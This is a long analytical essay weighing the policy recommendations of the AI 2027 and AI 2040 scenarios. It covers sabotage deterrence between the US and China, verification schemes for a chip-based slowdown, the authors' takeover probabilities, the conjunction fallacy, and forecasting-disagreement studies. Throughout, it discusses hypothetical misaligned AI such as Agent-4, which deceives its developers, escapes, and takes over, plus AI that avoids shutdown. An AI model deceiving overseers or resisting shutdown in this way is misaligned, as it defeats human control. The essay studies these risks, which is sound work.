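*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a related claim. Its authors, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, expect rivals to sabotage any state that bids for dominance through AI, starting with espionage and covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation of the major AI powers.

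If they are right, a lead is hard to turn into a decisive advantage, because the closer a country gets, the more reason others have to stop it. China probably has some means of stopping the United States. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that the United States relies on Chinese manufacturers for key data centre components, and that its AI supply chain is vulnerable to operations meant to cut it off.

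There are several good replies. China would have to notice the bid in time, but an intelligence explosion could happen inside a building that looks unchanged from a satellite. At OpenBrain's pace in September 2027, each week China took to notice would allow a year of ordinary progress. The threshold for an attack is vague, since nobody has agreed which training run counts as a bid for dominance. American leaders may also not believe the threat, because a cyberattack might delay the leading project by only a few weeks and a missile strike on American soil could start a nuclear war.

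America could also sabotage China. If it can reliably disable DeepCent's data centres, OpenBrain can stop using Agent-4 without losing its lead, and the committee has an option that it dismissed as far-fetched. Deterrence by sabotage conflicts with tighter laboratory security, one of the most popular recommendations in this debate. The better America protects its laboratories from Chinese intelligence, the harder it becomes for China to see what they are doing or to stop them. There is still reason to secure laboratories, because theft by terrorists or criminals would be dangerous in any case. But a government that hardens its data centres while racing removes something that might have reassured its rivals.

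### Whether defence can keep up

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that *AI 2027* gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly where it was. Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and funds work on defence against pandemics. He objects to the end of the scenario's race branch, where the people who die have hardly any protection even though their world has cures for most diseases.

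His main example is the bioweapon. Better ventilation and ultraviolet lamps might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. Sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it by a further factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by another 1.5. Together, these measures would reduce spread by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. Someone with measles, among the most contagious diseases known, infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that number to one or below, so an outbreak would not grow. Sensors that detect unfamiliar genetic sequences in the air would also make it hard for a dozen pathogens to infect almost everyone unnoticed.

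Vitalik argues that a good chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already has a comfortable position and a lot to lose. He doesn't claim that people would win such a war. These measures wouldn't stop mosquito-sized drones, for instance. He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If attackers and defenders both have superb bug-finding tools, developers can fix the bugs before they release their code. Someone facing a superhumanly persuasive AI could use a slightly weaker one to point out its tricks.

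His policy advice overlaps with that of Kokotajlo's group. He favours slowing down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and he wants more transparency from AI companies. But he thinks helping one well-meaning laboratory win becomes riskier, because defence is hopeless mainly when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He would spread AI capabilities more widely, be less hostile to openly released models, and spend more on making buildings, software and people harder to attack. He also warns that military projects will seek exemptions from any treaty.

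The best answer to Vitalik is that the attacker may control the defences. In the race ending, the AI that aims to eliminate people also designs their medicines, writes their software and advises their governments. China's AI, the second strongest, is misaligned too and strikes a bargain with it. Air filters and sensors are of little use if the attacker controls the factory that makes them or the network they report to. Vitalik anticipates much of this, since he says his defences need local security forces that the leading AI doesn't control and can't hack all at once. His proposal therefore requires at least one capable AI that people can trust, close behind the leader, and defences that are in place before the leader becomes dominant. A nine-month takeoff leaves little time for that, and he acknowledges that his arguments get stronger as timelines get longer.

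His objection is therefore weak as a prediction about the world of *AI 2027*, where several assumptions work against defence at once, but much stronger as a reason to change those assumptions. Whether better defences favour racing or slowing depends on what they defend against. In the earlier example, slowing down removed 0.20 of expected loss from AI and added 0.10 from the rival. If better defences halve the damage a rogue AI can do but don't help against China, slowing removes only 0.10 and still adds 0.10, so the two strategies are equal. If they instead halve the harm from a Chinese victory, slowing removes 0.20 and adds only 0.05, which makes it even more attractive than before.

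Spreading AI widely also carries a risk. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo said that the good side should win most contests against terrorists with AI, but that biology may be an exception because a single attacker needs only one good pathogen. He proposes spreading access to AI among many companies and countries but keeping the model weights secret, so that terrorists who use a model can't remove its safeguards.

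### From failed talks to Plan A

Kokotajlo's group has written one scenario in which diplomacy fails and another in which it succeeds. In *AI 2027*, China's treaty overtures fail in August 2027, two months before the committee votes. In Plan A, the recommended scenario in *AI 2040*, an American president proposes a slowdown in 2029 and China accepts.

*AI 2040* also has four shorter stories in which the president chooses something else. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the scenario, describes one of them, Plan S, in which China agrees to a global halt. Negotiations fail in the other three because, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, the United States won't let China check American compliance. In Plan C, the United States turns away Chinese inspectors, and the leading company uses a little of its lead to work on safety instead. The assumption that the United States will let foreign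 inspectors into its data centres is therefore load-bearing for the whole proposal.

Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously currently and believe that time is on their side. As long as that remains true, he doesn't expect them to want a deal. They might change their minds after more incidents with rogue AI, or after concluding that America's advantage in chips will keep them behind until superintelligence arrives. Plan A also offers China something substantial. Companies everywhere would have to publish how they train their models, so America would give up its lead in algorithms, though it would keep its lead in computing power.

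The governments don't need to trust each other's statements, at least in principle, because chips are hard to hide. A few factories make them, and most of the useful ones sit in enormous data centres that need conspicuous amounts of electricity. The verification works roughly as follows:

1. Companies declare their chips. The first declarations cover anyone who has bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and within a year the threshold falls to about 2,800. Analysts compare buyers' lists with sellers' lists and look for unexplained data centres in satellite images.
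2. All new training stops for about six months while each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. Existing data centres can keep serving customers once technicians have fitted devices that reveal any large training run.
3. Training resumes in new data centres that publish their research activity, so rival companies and foreign governments can see what is going on. Conversations with customers stay private.
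4. Each side gets the means to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapses. The chips could stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. America could also build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could seize them without bombing anyone's home territory.

Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that monitoring would then add about 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. These are small sums for an industry of this size. The greater losses are the delay and the economic value of any chips that have to stand idle.

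Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that many of the essential systems don't exist yet. Kokotajlo answers that the deal could start without them. Inspectors could physically check that the chips are cold and switched off while engineers spend six to 18 months building the monitored data centres. Starting this way would be much more expensive because idle chips earn nothing, which is a strong reason to develop the missing systems now. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, also expects rules for large data centres to become verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

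### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Inspectors won't find everything. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the team's estimate that they could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and says a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. (According to Hamamoto, the scenario itself has each side confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.)

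This is more reassuring the more research speed depends on chips. Suppose the whole industry, racing at full speed, would get through takeoff in one year. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, a project with 1% of the chips works at a tenth of the speed and needs ten years. If chips hardly matter and speed rises only with the tenth root, the same project needs about 19 months. The exponents are invented, but they show that the disputed importance of computing power determines whether anyone can police an agreement, as well as how fast takeoff would be.

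Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the big companies to get there in a few months, and so fear the race even more. He is right, and this answers people who think cheating makes the deal worse than no deal. But it doesn't change how hard cheating is to detect. If chips matter little, racing is very dangerous, a treaty on chips doesn't work, and the case for Plan A becomes a case for controlling research itself.

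A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raises this objection, arguing that someone may discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that it needs only modest hardware. Plan A tries to reduce this danger by getting most of its progress from more chips and restricting new algorithms, because a government can't undo a discovery the way it can switch off a data centre. But the plan also requires companies to publish their research, which would help any hidden project. The commenter would prefer to restrict what researchers may tell each other. That would slow secret work, but it would also make it much harder for outsiders to notice that a company was doing something dangerous.

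### What happens if the deal breaks down

An agreement that collapses after a few years could be worse than none, because companies would have kept building data centres in the meantime and the eventual takeoff could be faster. In Kokotajlo's example, a takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2029 might last only a month in 2033. For this reason, Plan A gives each side the ability to destroy the other's new chips, which makes the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect part of a negotiated agreement.

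The threat to destroy chips may not be credible. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, raised Tom Davidson's argument that if America destroys China's chips, China will destroy America's, and by then both economies will depend on them. A government that breaks the deal might therefore reasonably bet that nobody will retaliate. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen. He wants destroying chips to do so much damage that governments would do it only to stop something they fear even more, and he thinks a project they don't fear that much is probably less dangerous. His answer depends heavily on officials judging the danger correctly, and he names bad judgment by regulators as the most likely way for Plan A to fail.

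Davidson would have countries agree to stop building data centres but let algorithms improve. If the agreement broke down, they would still have to build the chips before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but prefers his own version, arguing that algorithmic progress can't be reversed and that safe methods may need plenty of computing power.

Friedman's deeper objection is that monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rules as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. The history of arms control partly supports him. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades before expiring in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A aims for about ten years rather than fifty mainly for this reason.

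*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and would postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely. It concedes that the agreement would give up America's technological lead and hurt industry and financial markets, and that inspections might leak sensitive information. Kokotajlo says that he might favour an indefinite halt if he became convinced that countries could keep stable deals for decades. But he would want something faster if even a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting the Chinese government. People who share nearly all his fears about AI can therefore disagree about a halt because they disagree about how long an agreement would last.

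### The odds the authors give

The authors' odds that governments adopt Plan A have appeared in two versions. Besides the 5–20% mentioned at the start, Hamamoto, citing the scenario's supplements as of October 2026, gives 3–15% as the range across five of its authors. The same supplement has Lifland's estimates of how each plan would turn out if America attempted it from early 2029:

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Authors' odds that it happens |
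|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the extra time | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland estimates a 28% chance of takeover even under the recommended plan, and the individual authors' estimates range from 19% to 30%. Kokotajlo gives a lower figure of 15% for total catastrophe, but still compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. These numbers are all guesses and don't quite fit together. Lifland says he is confident only that Plan A is much better than the others in the table.

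A low chance of adoption is a weaker objection than it seems, because it includes the chance that no president ever tries. Suppose a president tries, has a 20% chance of success, and falls back on Plan C if the attempt fails. The chance of avoiding takeover is then 0.2 × 72% + 0.8 × 40% ≈ 46%, compared with 40% for going straight to Plan C. The attempt is worthwhile unless failed talks would reduce Plan C's chances from 40% to below 32%. That could happen if China used the talks to catch up, so an American negotiator would want to keep them short.

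The group's role-playing exercises offer slight support for trying to reach a deal. In about 100 games, players representing America and China quite often agreed to shut down their data centres, but usually after an AI had already escaped. About ten games began with both governments informally committed to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In one that failed, the players limited computing power without making research transparent, learned little about alignment, and then raced under a new administration. The players weren't real heads of government, and Kokotajlo's team designed the games, so the results are better evidence about how a deal might fail than about how likely a deal is.

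Since publishing Plan A, Kokotajlo has also questioned its assumption that America has to wait for China. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. For example, it could require them to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers. They now use perhaps half of it for research and training. He guesses that this rule would slow progress by 25–50%. China would gain a little ground, but it would slow down too, because much of its progress comes from copying American work. If he is right, the lack of a treaty is no reason to race at full speed, though it would still limit how long America could safely stop.

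### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Real diplomacy has gone somewhat further than the failed overtures in *AI 2027*, but not far. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could help in a crisis like the scenario's in October 2027, when neither government knows what the other's AI is doing.

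Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

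The two governments have not announced any limit on training, declaration of chips or right to inspect data centres. The one specific commitment Bessent described is among the hardest to check, because a country can't easily see who made a decision inside another country's armed forces. *Verification for International AI Governance* is similarly pessimistic about detailed rules for AI in weapons. Allowing a few Chinese inspectors to count chips in an American data centre, and Americans to do the same in China, would be a more useful signpost for Plan A than another statement about human control.

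## The defence that the detail is only illustrative

Kokotajlo's group could not have known in April 2025 that Trump and Xi would discuss AI in Shenzhen, but a defender of *AI 2027* would say that such surprises don't matter. On this view, the events in a detailed story are only examples, and its conclusions rest on a few points that would hold even if almost nothing else in the story came true. Two such points are that an AI may deceive its developers and that competition discourages them from stopping to check.

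### The case for writing in detail

Lifland included unlikely events because he thought a writer who always picks the most likely one ends up with a future that is far too calm. The arithmetic supports him. Imagine 20 possible surprises over the next few years, each with an independent 10% chance. The single most likely course of events is that none happens, with a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%. A story in which two particular surprises happen and the other 18 don't has a probability of only 0.15%. But there is an 88% chance of at least one surprise and a 29% chance of exactly two. The story with two surprises is therefore a better guide to what the period will be like, even though the story with none is about 80 times as probable.

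Mowshowitz defends Plan A on these grounds in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, writing that a scenario "without any unlikely events is itself even more unlikely". That is true if he means that all futures without unlikely events are together less likely than all futures with them, but not if he is comparing one story of each kind.

Detail can also reveal that a plan is missing something. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project proposes testing a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next and whether everyone is acting in their own interests. Take the proposal that governments should retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI, as they did after earlier waves of automation. Its supporters would have to write about a world where AI does all office work. The workers might move to manual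 jobs, but the supporters would then have to decide whether there are enough of those jobs and how soon automated researchers will build robots that can do them too, which are easy questions to miss when simply calling for retraining.

The project's best example comes from its own work on what became Plan A. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. While writing this, they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, much of which didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the American effort to develop Covid vaccines. They say this changed their real policy priorities as well as the plot.

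Many paths can also lead to the same danger. Neuralese and the theft of Agent-2, for example, both have plausible substitutes. A writer has to choose one path, but the choice makes little difference if every path ends with a committee that can't trust its AI and has a rival close behind.

Finally, a detailed story can persuade someone that an outcome is possible without showing that it is likely. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains the difference with a die that has a star on one side and might have one on three others. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, because only one side definitely has a star. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might answer 4/6. The answers are far apart because you know so little about the die, and CSET argues that ignorance is also the main source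 of uncertainty about AI. *AI 2027* is much more useful for judging what could happen than how likely it is.

### What scenario scrutiny can establish

The verification example supports the defence well. An agreement that relies on inspections needs some way to carry them out, whatever the leading company is called and whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2035. A careful planner might have found the same gap by listing the agreement's assumptions, as Dewar recommends, but the team noticed it only when they tried to write the story.

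Finding a gap is easier than filling it, however. A writer can add a verification programme in one sentence and have it succeed on schedule, but only engineers can say whether the technology would be ready in time. Alexander acknowledges this freedom in Astral Codex Ten, saying that America is wise in Plan A "by narrative fiat" while its rivals have to behave believably. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a construction firm submits with its bid. The client should insist on seeing a blueprint, but shouldn't award the contract just because the firm has drawn one.

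A scenario can mislead when people use it to reject a policy. The AI Futures Project asks what legal liability for AI companies would achieve in October 2027, with Agent-4 under suspicion and DeepCent two months behind, and concludes that it would hardly help. That is right for that month, but largely because the scenario's takeoff is so fast. If takeoff lasted ten years, courts could hear cases about Agent-3 long before anyone built Agent-4. The project accepts that someone who worries mainly about misuse may have a different scenario in mind, in which liability does more good. But anyone who rejects liability because it fails in *AI 2027* has to defend the speed of takeoff and can't call it illustrative.

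The test also depends on what the writer thinks to ask. A commenter under the essay objects that countries don't reliably follow their incentives, citing American tariffs and export controls. Under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, another commenter praises its detail but notices that the American government never takes over the AI companies, although it has the legal means and strong political motives. Readers may overlook an omission like this, though they can easily argue with a detail on the page.

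### One path and many

The usual objection to detailed forecasts rests on the conjunction rule of probability, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. If a story needs five independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the whole story has a 0.8^5 ≈ 33% chance, so it probably won't happen even though every step is likely. Aschenbrenner's case for a wartime economy needs five claims about AI and China to be true, so even a reader who finds each of them quite convincing could reasonably doubt the conclusion.

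Multiplying like this can exaggerate the problem, because the steps in a story often make one another more likely. If AI speeds up research enormously, superintelligence soon afterwards is much less surprising. If the first step has an 80% chance, and each of the other four has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 65% chance. A critic who multiplies probabilities has to estimate each step assuming the previous ones have happened.

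A recommendation also doesn't depend on one particular story coming true. Suppose it would be right in any of three stories, each with five independent steps that are 80% likely. Each story then has about a 33% chance of coming true. If the stories are also independent of one another, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − (1 − 0.33)^3 ≈ 70%, so the recommendation is more than twice as likely to be right as any single story is to come true.

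Real alternatives are rarely this independent. If the three stories have some of their five steps in common, the chance that at least one comes true falls:

| Steps in common | Chance that at least one story comes true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 5 | 33% |

Adding more stories can't raise their total probability above the chance that all the shared steps happen. With four shared steps at 80% each, that limit is 0.8^4 ≈ 41%.

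The alternative versions of *AI 2027* share most of their main assumptions. Agent-4 may want knowledge or high scores, and its successors may kill people with pathogens or drones, but in nearly every version AI speeds up research enormously, the AI is willing to deceive its developers, and a rival is close behind. If each of these three assumptions had an independent 60% chance of being true, the versions that need all three would have a combined probability of at most about 22%, and inventing another way to steal a model would not raise that limit. The versions may also share a hidden mistake, because one small team with one model of AI progress will tend to err in the same direction in every story it writes.

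A 22% chance may still be enough to act on. A precaution that costs $1 million and prevents a $10 million loss is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing it is above 10%. But this assumes that an unnecessary precaution wastes only the money spent on it. Giving up a lead over China as a precaution could do serious harm if alignment turned out to be easy. Anyone who counts the paths on which slowing down helps also has to count those on which it does harm.

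### How detail changes people's estimates

People often break the conjunction rule when the extra detail fits what they already know. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described an imaginary woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, and had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. When asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

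Their experiments on forecasts are more relevant to scenarios. In April 1982, 245 students estimated the chances of various events in 1983. Half of them considered a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their average estimate was 2.2%. The others considered an earthquake in California that caused a flood that deadly, and their average was 3.1%, although an earthquake is only one possible cause of such a flood. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of very high estimates.)

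Tversky and Kahneman found the same error among 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul that July, most of them professional analysts. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a 0.47% chance, more than three times as high, that this would happen and that Russia would invade Poland.

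Such additions seem to persuade readers because they supply a plausible cause. In another problem, Tversky and Kahneman told students about a man picked at random from a health survey. 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. Scenarios consist largely of causes and effects, so readers have many chances to make this mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, applies the lesson to futurists in *Conjunction Fallacy*, so the warning doesn't come only from people who think fears about AI are exaggerated.

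A defender can point out that each forecaster in the Polish example saw only one version of the question, so nobody gave two contradictory answers. The invasion may have reminded one group of a real cause that the other group overlooked. If so, the detail helped, and the other group's estimate was too low. But a forecaster who learns from the detail in this way should raise the estimate for a suspension from any cause, and still think the version with the invasion less likely.

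Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios make an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. A plan with 20 independent weak points, each with a 5% chance of failing, has a 64% chance of failing somewhere. A reader who has just read about the plan succeeding at every step may not think of this, so the warning applies particularly to Plan A. Conversely, a disaster with many possible causes could be more likely than any one story about it suggests.

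Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would get into a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of its season record did not differ. Having students explain the outcome as well as imagine it made no difference in either experiment.

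In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested whether repeatedly imagining an event makes it seem more plausible. They had 30 students imagine 90 encounters, each with a different combination of a person, place and object they knew. A third were meant to be pleasant, a third unpleasant and a third neutral. The next day, the students imagined half of the encounters four more times and the rest once more, then rated how plausible each one was from 1 to 5. The average rating for unpleasant encounters was 2.27 after one repetition and 2.77 after four. For pleasant ones it was 2.47 and 2.81. Ratings for neutral encounters did not differ significantly.

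The students had instructions not to add anything when they repeated an encounter, but the repeated encounters still seemed more detailed to them. Students whose plausibility ratings rose more also tended to report larger increases in detail and emotional arousal. This correlation doesn't establish that the detail made the encounters seem more plausible.

Neither study involved AI, a long text or a policy decision, so they can't show how *AI 2027* affected its readers. It also isn't clear that repetition made the students' judgments worse, since they had at first rated the emotional encounters as less plausible than the neutral ones, and repetition removed the difference. People who dismiss a frightening future because they have never pictured it might similarly become more accurate after reading about it. But they might also become less accurate, and the future would feel about as plausible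 to them in either case.

There is some evidence that thinking in scenarios improves forecasts. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues gave some participants about 45 minutes of training in how to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Others learned about probability, including how to use the record of similar past events, and a third group had no training. In the first year, the people with scenario training were more accurate than those with none, but less accurate than those with probability training.

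The differences were small. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), forecasters working alone averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training in the first week of a question. The questions stayed open for only about 100 days on average, so it is hard to say what this means for forecasts of AGI. The scenario training taught people to consider many futures and warned them not to predict too much change. This result therefore supports writing several scenarios more than a single long one.

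### When detail persuades and nobody defends it

The AI Futures Project acknowledges much of this. A footnote in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* warns that people who write a scenario may overestimate its likelihood because it becomes easier to imagine than scenarios they haven't written. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic. The essay also warns that writers can become more confident while remaining confused about parts of the story they glossed over, and suggests the biggest risk may be anchoring too much on one scenario.

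The detail in *AI 2027* was also meant to help persuade people. Lifland told AXRP that the team hoped a scenario would feel "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and he thinks it did for many readers. When the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, it said summaries don't do either scenario justice because "the whole point was to be detailed and comprehensive".

This defence can protect a story from criticism of its details even when those details are what persuaded the reader. Suppose a reader finds the theft, the leaked memo and the committee's vote convincing, and becomes more worried about AI. A critic then shows that the theft is unlikely to happen as described, and a defender replies that it was only an example. The reply is correct, but a mere example shouldn't have made the reader more worried in the first place, so a defender who gives up the detail should also give up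 whatever confidence it added.

Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. Lifland recognises that including more strange events would give them more to attack, since any particular one will probably never happen. Someone who dismisses the whole scenario because the bioweapon sounds absurd is judging it by a replaceable detail, as is a reader who believes it because the bioweapon sounds realistic.

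Defenders can point out that *AI 2027* marks its uncertainty in supplements, footnotes, expandable boxes and a panel of numerical forecasts beside the story. This would be hard to do in the story itself because, as the AI Futures Project says, it is awkward to write, "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". This seems a fair reply to the charge that the team hid its doubts, since some of its published ranges are very wide.

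The defence is a weaker reply to the charge that readers can't tell which details matter. Readers can learn from a footnote that takeoff might be five times slower, but they still have to work out whether the committee should then vote differently. The supplements may also draw attention to the assumptions that are easiest to quantify, such as computing power, and away from misalignment, which matters more to the vote.

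The second ending doesn't solve this problem either. Lifland says the team included it partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. But both endings follow the same two years of events and share the same takeoff, deceptive AI and two-month gap. They show how different choices might turn out if those assumptions are right. Readers would have learned much more about what the advice depends on from a third ending in which Agent-4 was harmless, OpenBrain stopped anyway and China took the lead.

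### Whether a few cruxes explain the disagreement

If the conclusions rest on a few robust points, people on opposite sides should be able to say which points they disagree about and what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something like this in April and May 2023, before either narrative appeared. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with each other. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant 31.

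The concerned participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. This small convergence had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

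The participants also looked for cruxes, particularly questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

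A small average change can hide a large change in one direction. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a person starts with an estimate of 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. Reassurance would cut the estimate to 6.2%, but the more likely answer would raise it only to 29.7%. The question is a crux for this person, though it probably won't change their mind much.

The two groups also tended to have different cruxes. The concerned participants were most interested in alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know whether AI would help create lethal technologies or show harmful power-seeking in practice. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes, although people often argue about them. A list of cruxes from only one side may therefore leave out the questions that matter most to the other.

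The longer-term disagreement is easier to summarise. Both groups thought that AI would almost certainly surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, with medians of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. They differed over four main questions:

- how long it would take AI to get far beyond human ability in everything
- how often AI would develop goals that might lead to extinction
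- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond

The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The two groups were much closer on the probability of a range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% and 30%.

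A few questions therefore account for much of the disagreement, but evidence that arrives by 2030 probably won't settle it. Some of the remaining disagreement is about how to reason about the future. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps. Telling them that drones could replace the bioweapon wouldn't help, because the argument would have just as many steps.

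The study is small, and Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. Its questions were also about catastrophe rather than strategy, and two people who agree about the chance of catastrophe may still disagree about racing China. But the lack of convergence fits an earlier tournament, in which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers who had worked with their academic opponents reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

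### What a defender has to show

Someone who defends a detail as illustrative should state beforehand which assumptions the recommendation depends on, vary the other details, and show that the recommendation stays the same. Calling the detail illustrative after a critic has attacked it isn't enough.

Alexander does some of this when he introduces Plan A in Astral Codex Ten. He writes that if the world is heading only for a few impressive AI innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything" and none of the plan matters. He also tells readers they can ignore the date of the intelligence explosion. It begins in 2040 "just for narrative flow", and if the AIs need until 2100 to be sure it is safe, he says people should give them that long. Because he said both when the plan came out, he can't easily change his mind about what is essential when critics respond.

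The details also have to vary in ways that could undermine the recommendation, so moving DeepCent's datacentre away from Tianwan would not test it. The AI Futures Project asks people who propose modest policies how much they had to change their main scenario before the policy made a difference. A critic could similarly ask how much *AI 2027* has to change before slowing down becomes a mistake. With a two-month lead, making alignment much easier may be enough to make it one.

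One long story can't provide this variation. CFG, a European think tank, contrasts branching sets of scenarios, such as Shell's on energy security, with Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), a single detailed story about AI. The AI Futures Project says it wants to write many scenarios with different starting conditions, which would be a better test than adding footnotes to one.

It also helps if other people vary the details, since a writer may be reluctant to find that a favourite plan fails. Mowshowitz thinks Plan A would still work if the economic effects were much smaller than the team predicts. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* largely endorses the plan's advice but lists many small doubts about it and its predicted results. This is some evidence that those details aren't essential, but the reviewer had already written about a similar pause and expected competent governments to do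 something like it. An endorsement from someone who began by opposing the plan would be stronger evidence.

Finally, the recommendation has to be specific enough that changing a detail could make it wrong, as with the advice that OpenBrain should stop using Agent-4. That advice would still hold if the theft, the leak, Agent-4's particular goals and the way people die were different, so a defender can fairly call those details illustrative. A defender who also calls OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent illustrative has to explain why OpenBrain should stop even without that lead.

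## Which recommendations survive when the assumptions change

We can also test what a recommendation depends on by asking whether people who reject the story's assumptions still agree with its advice. Readers could do this in November 2025, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with two of their best-known critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The sixth author, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

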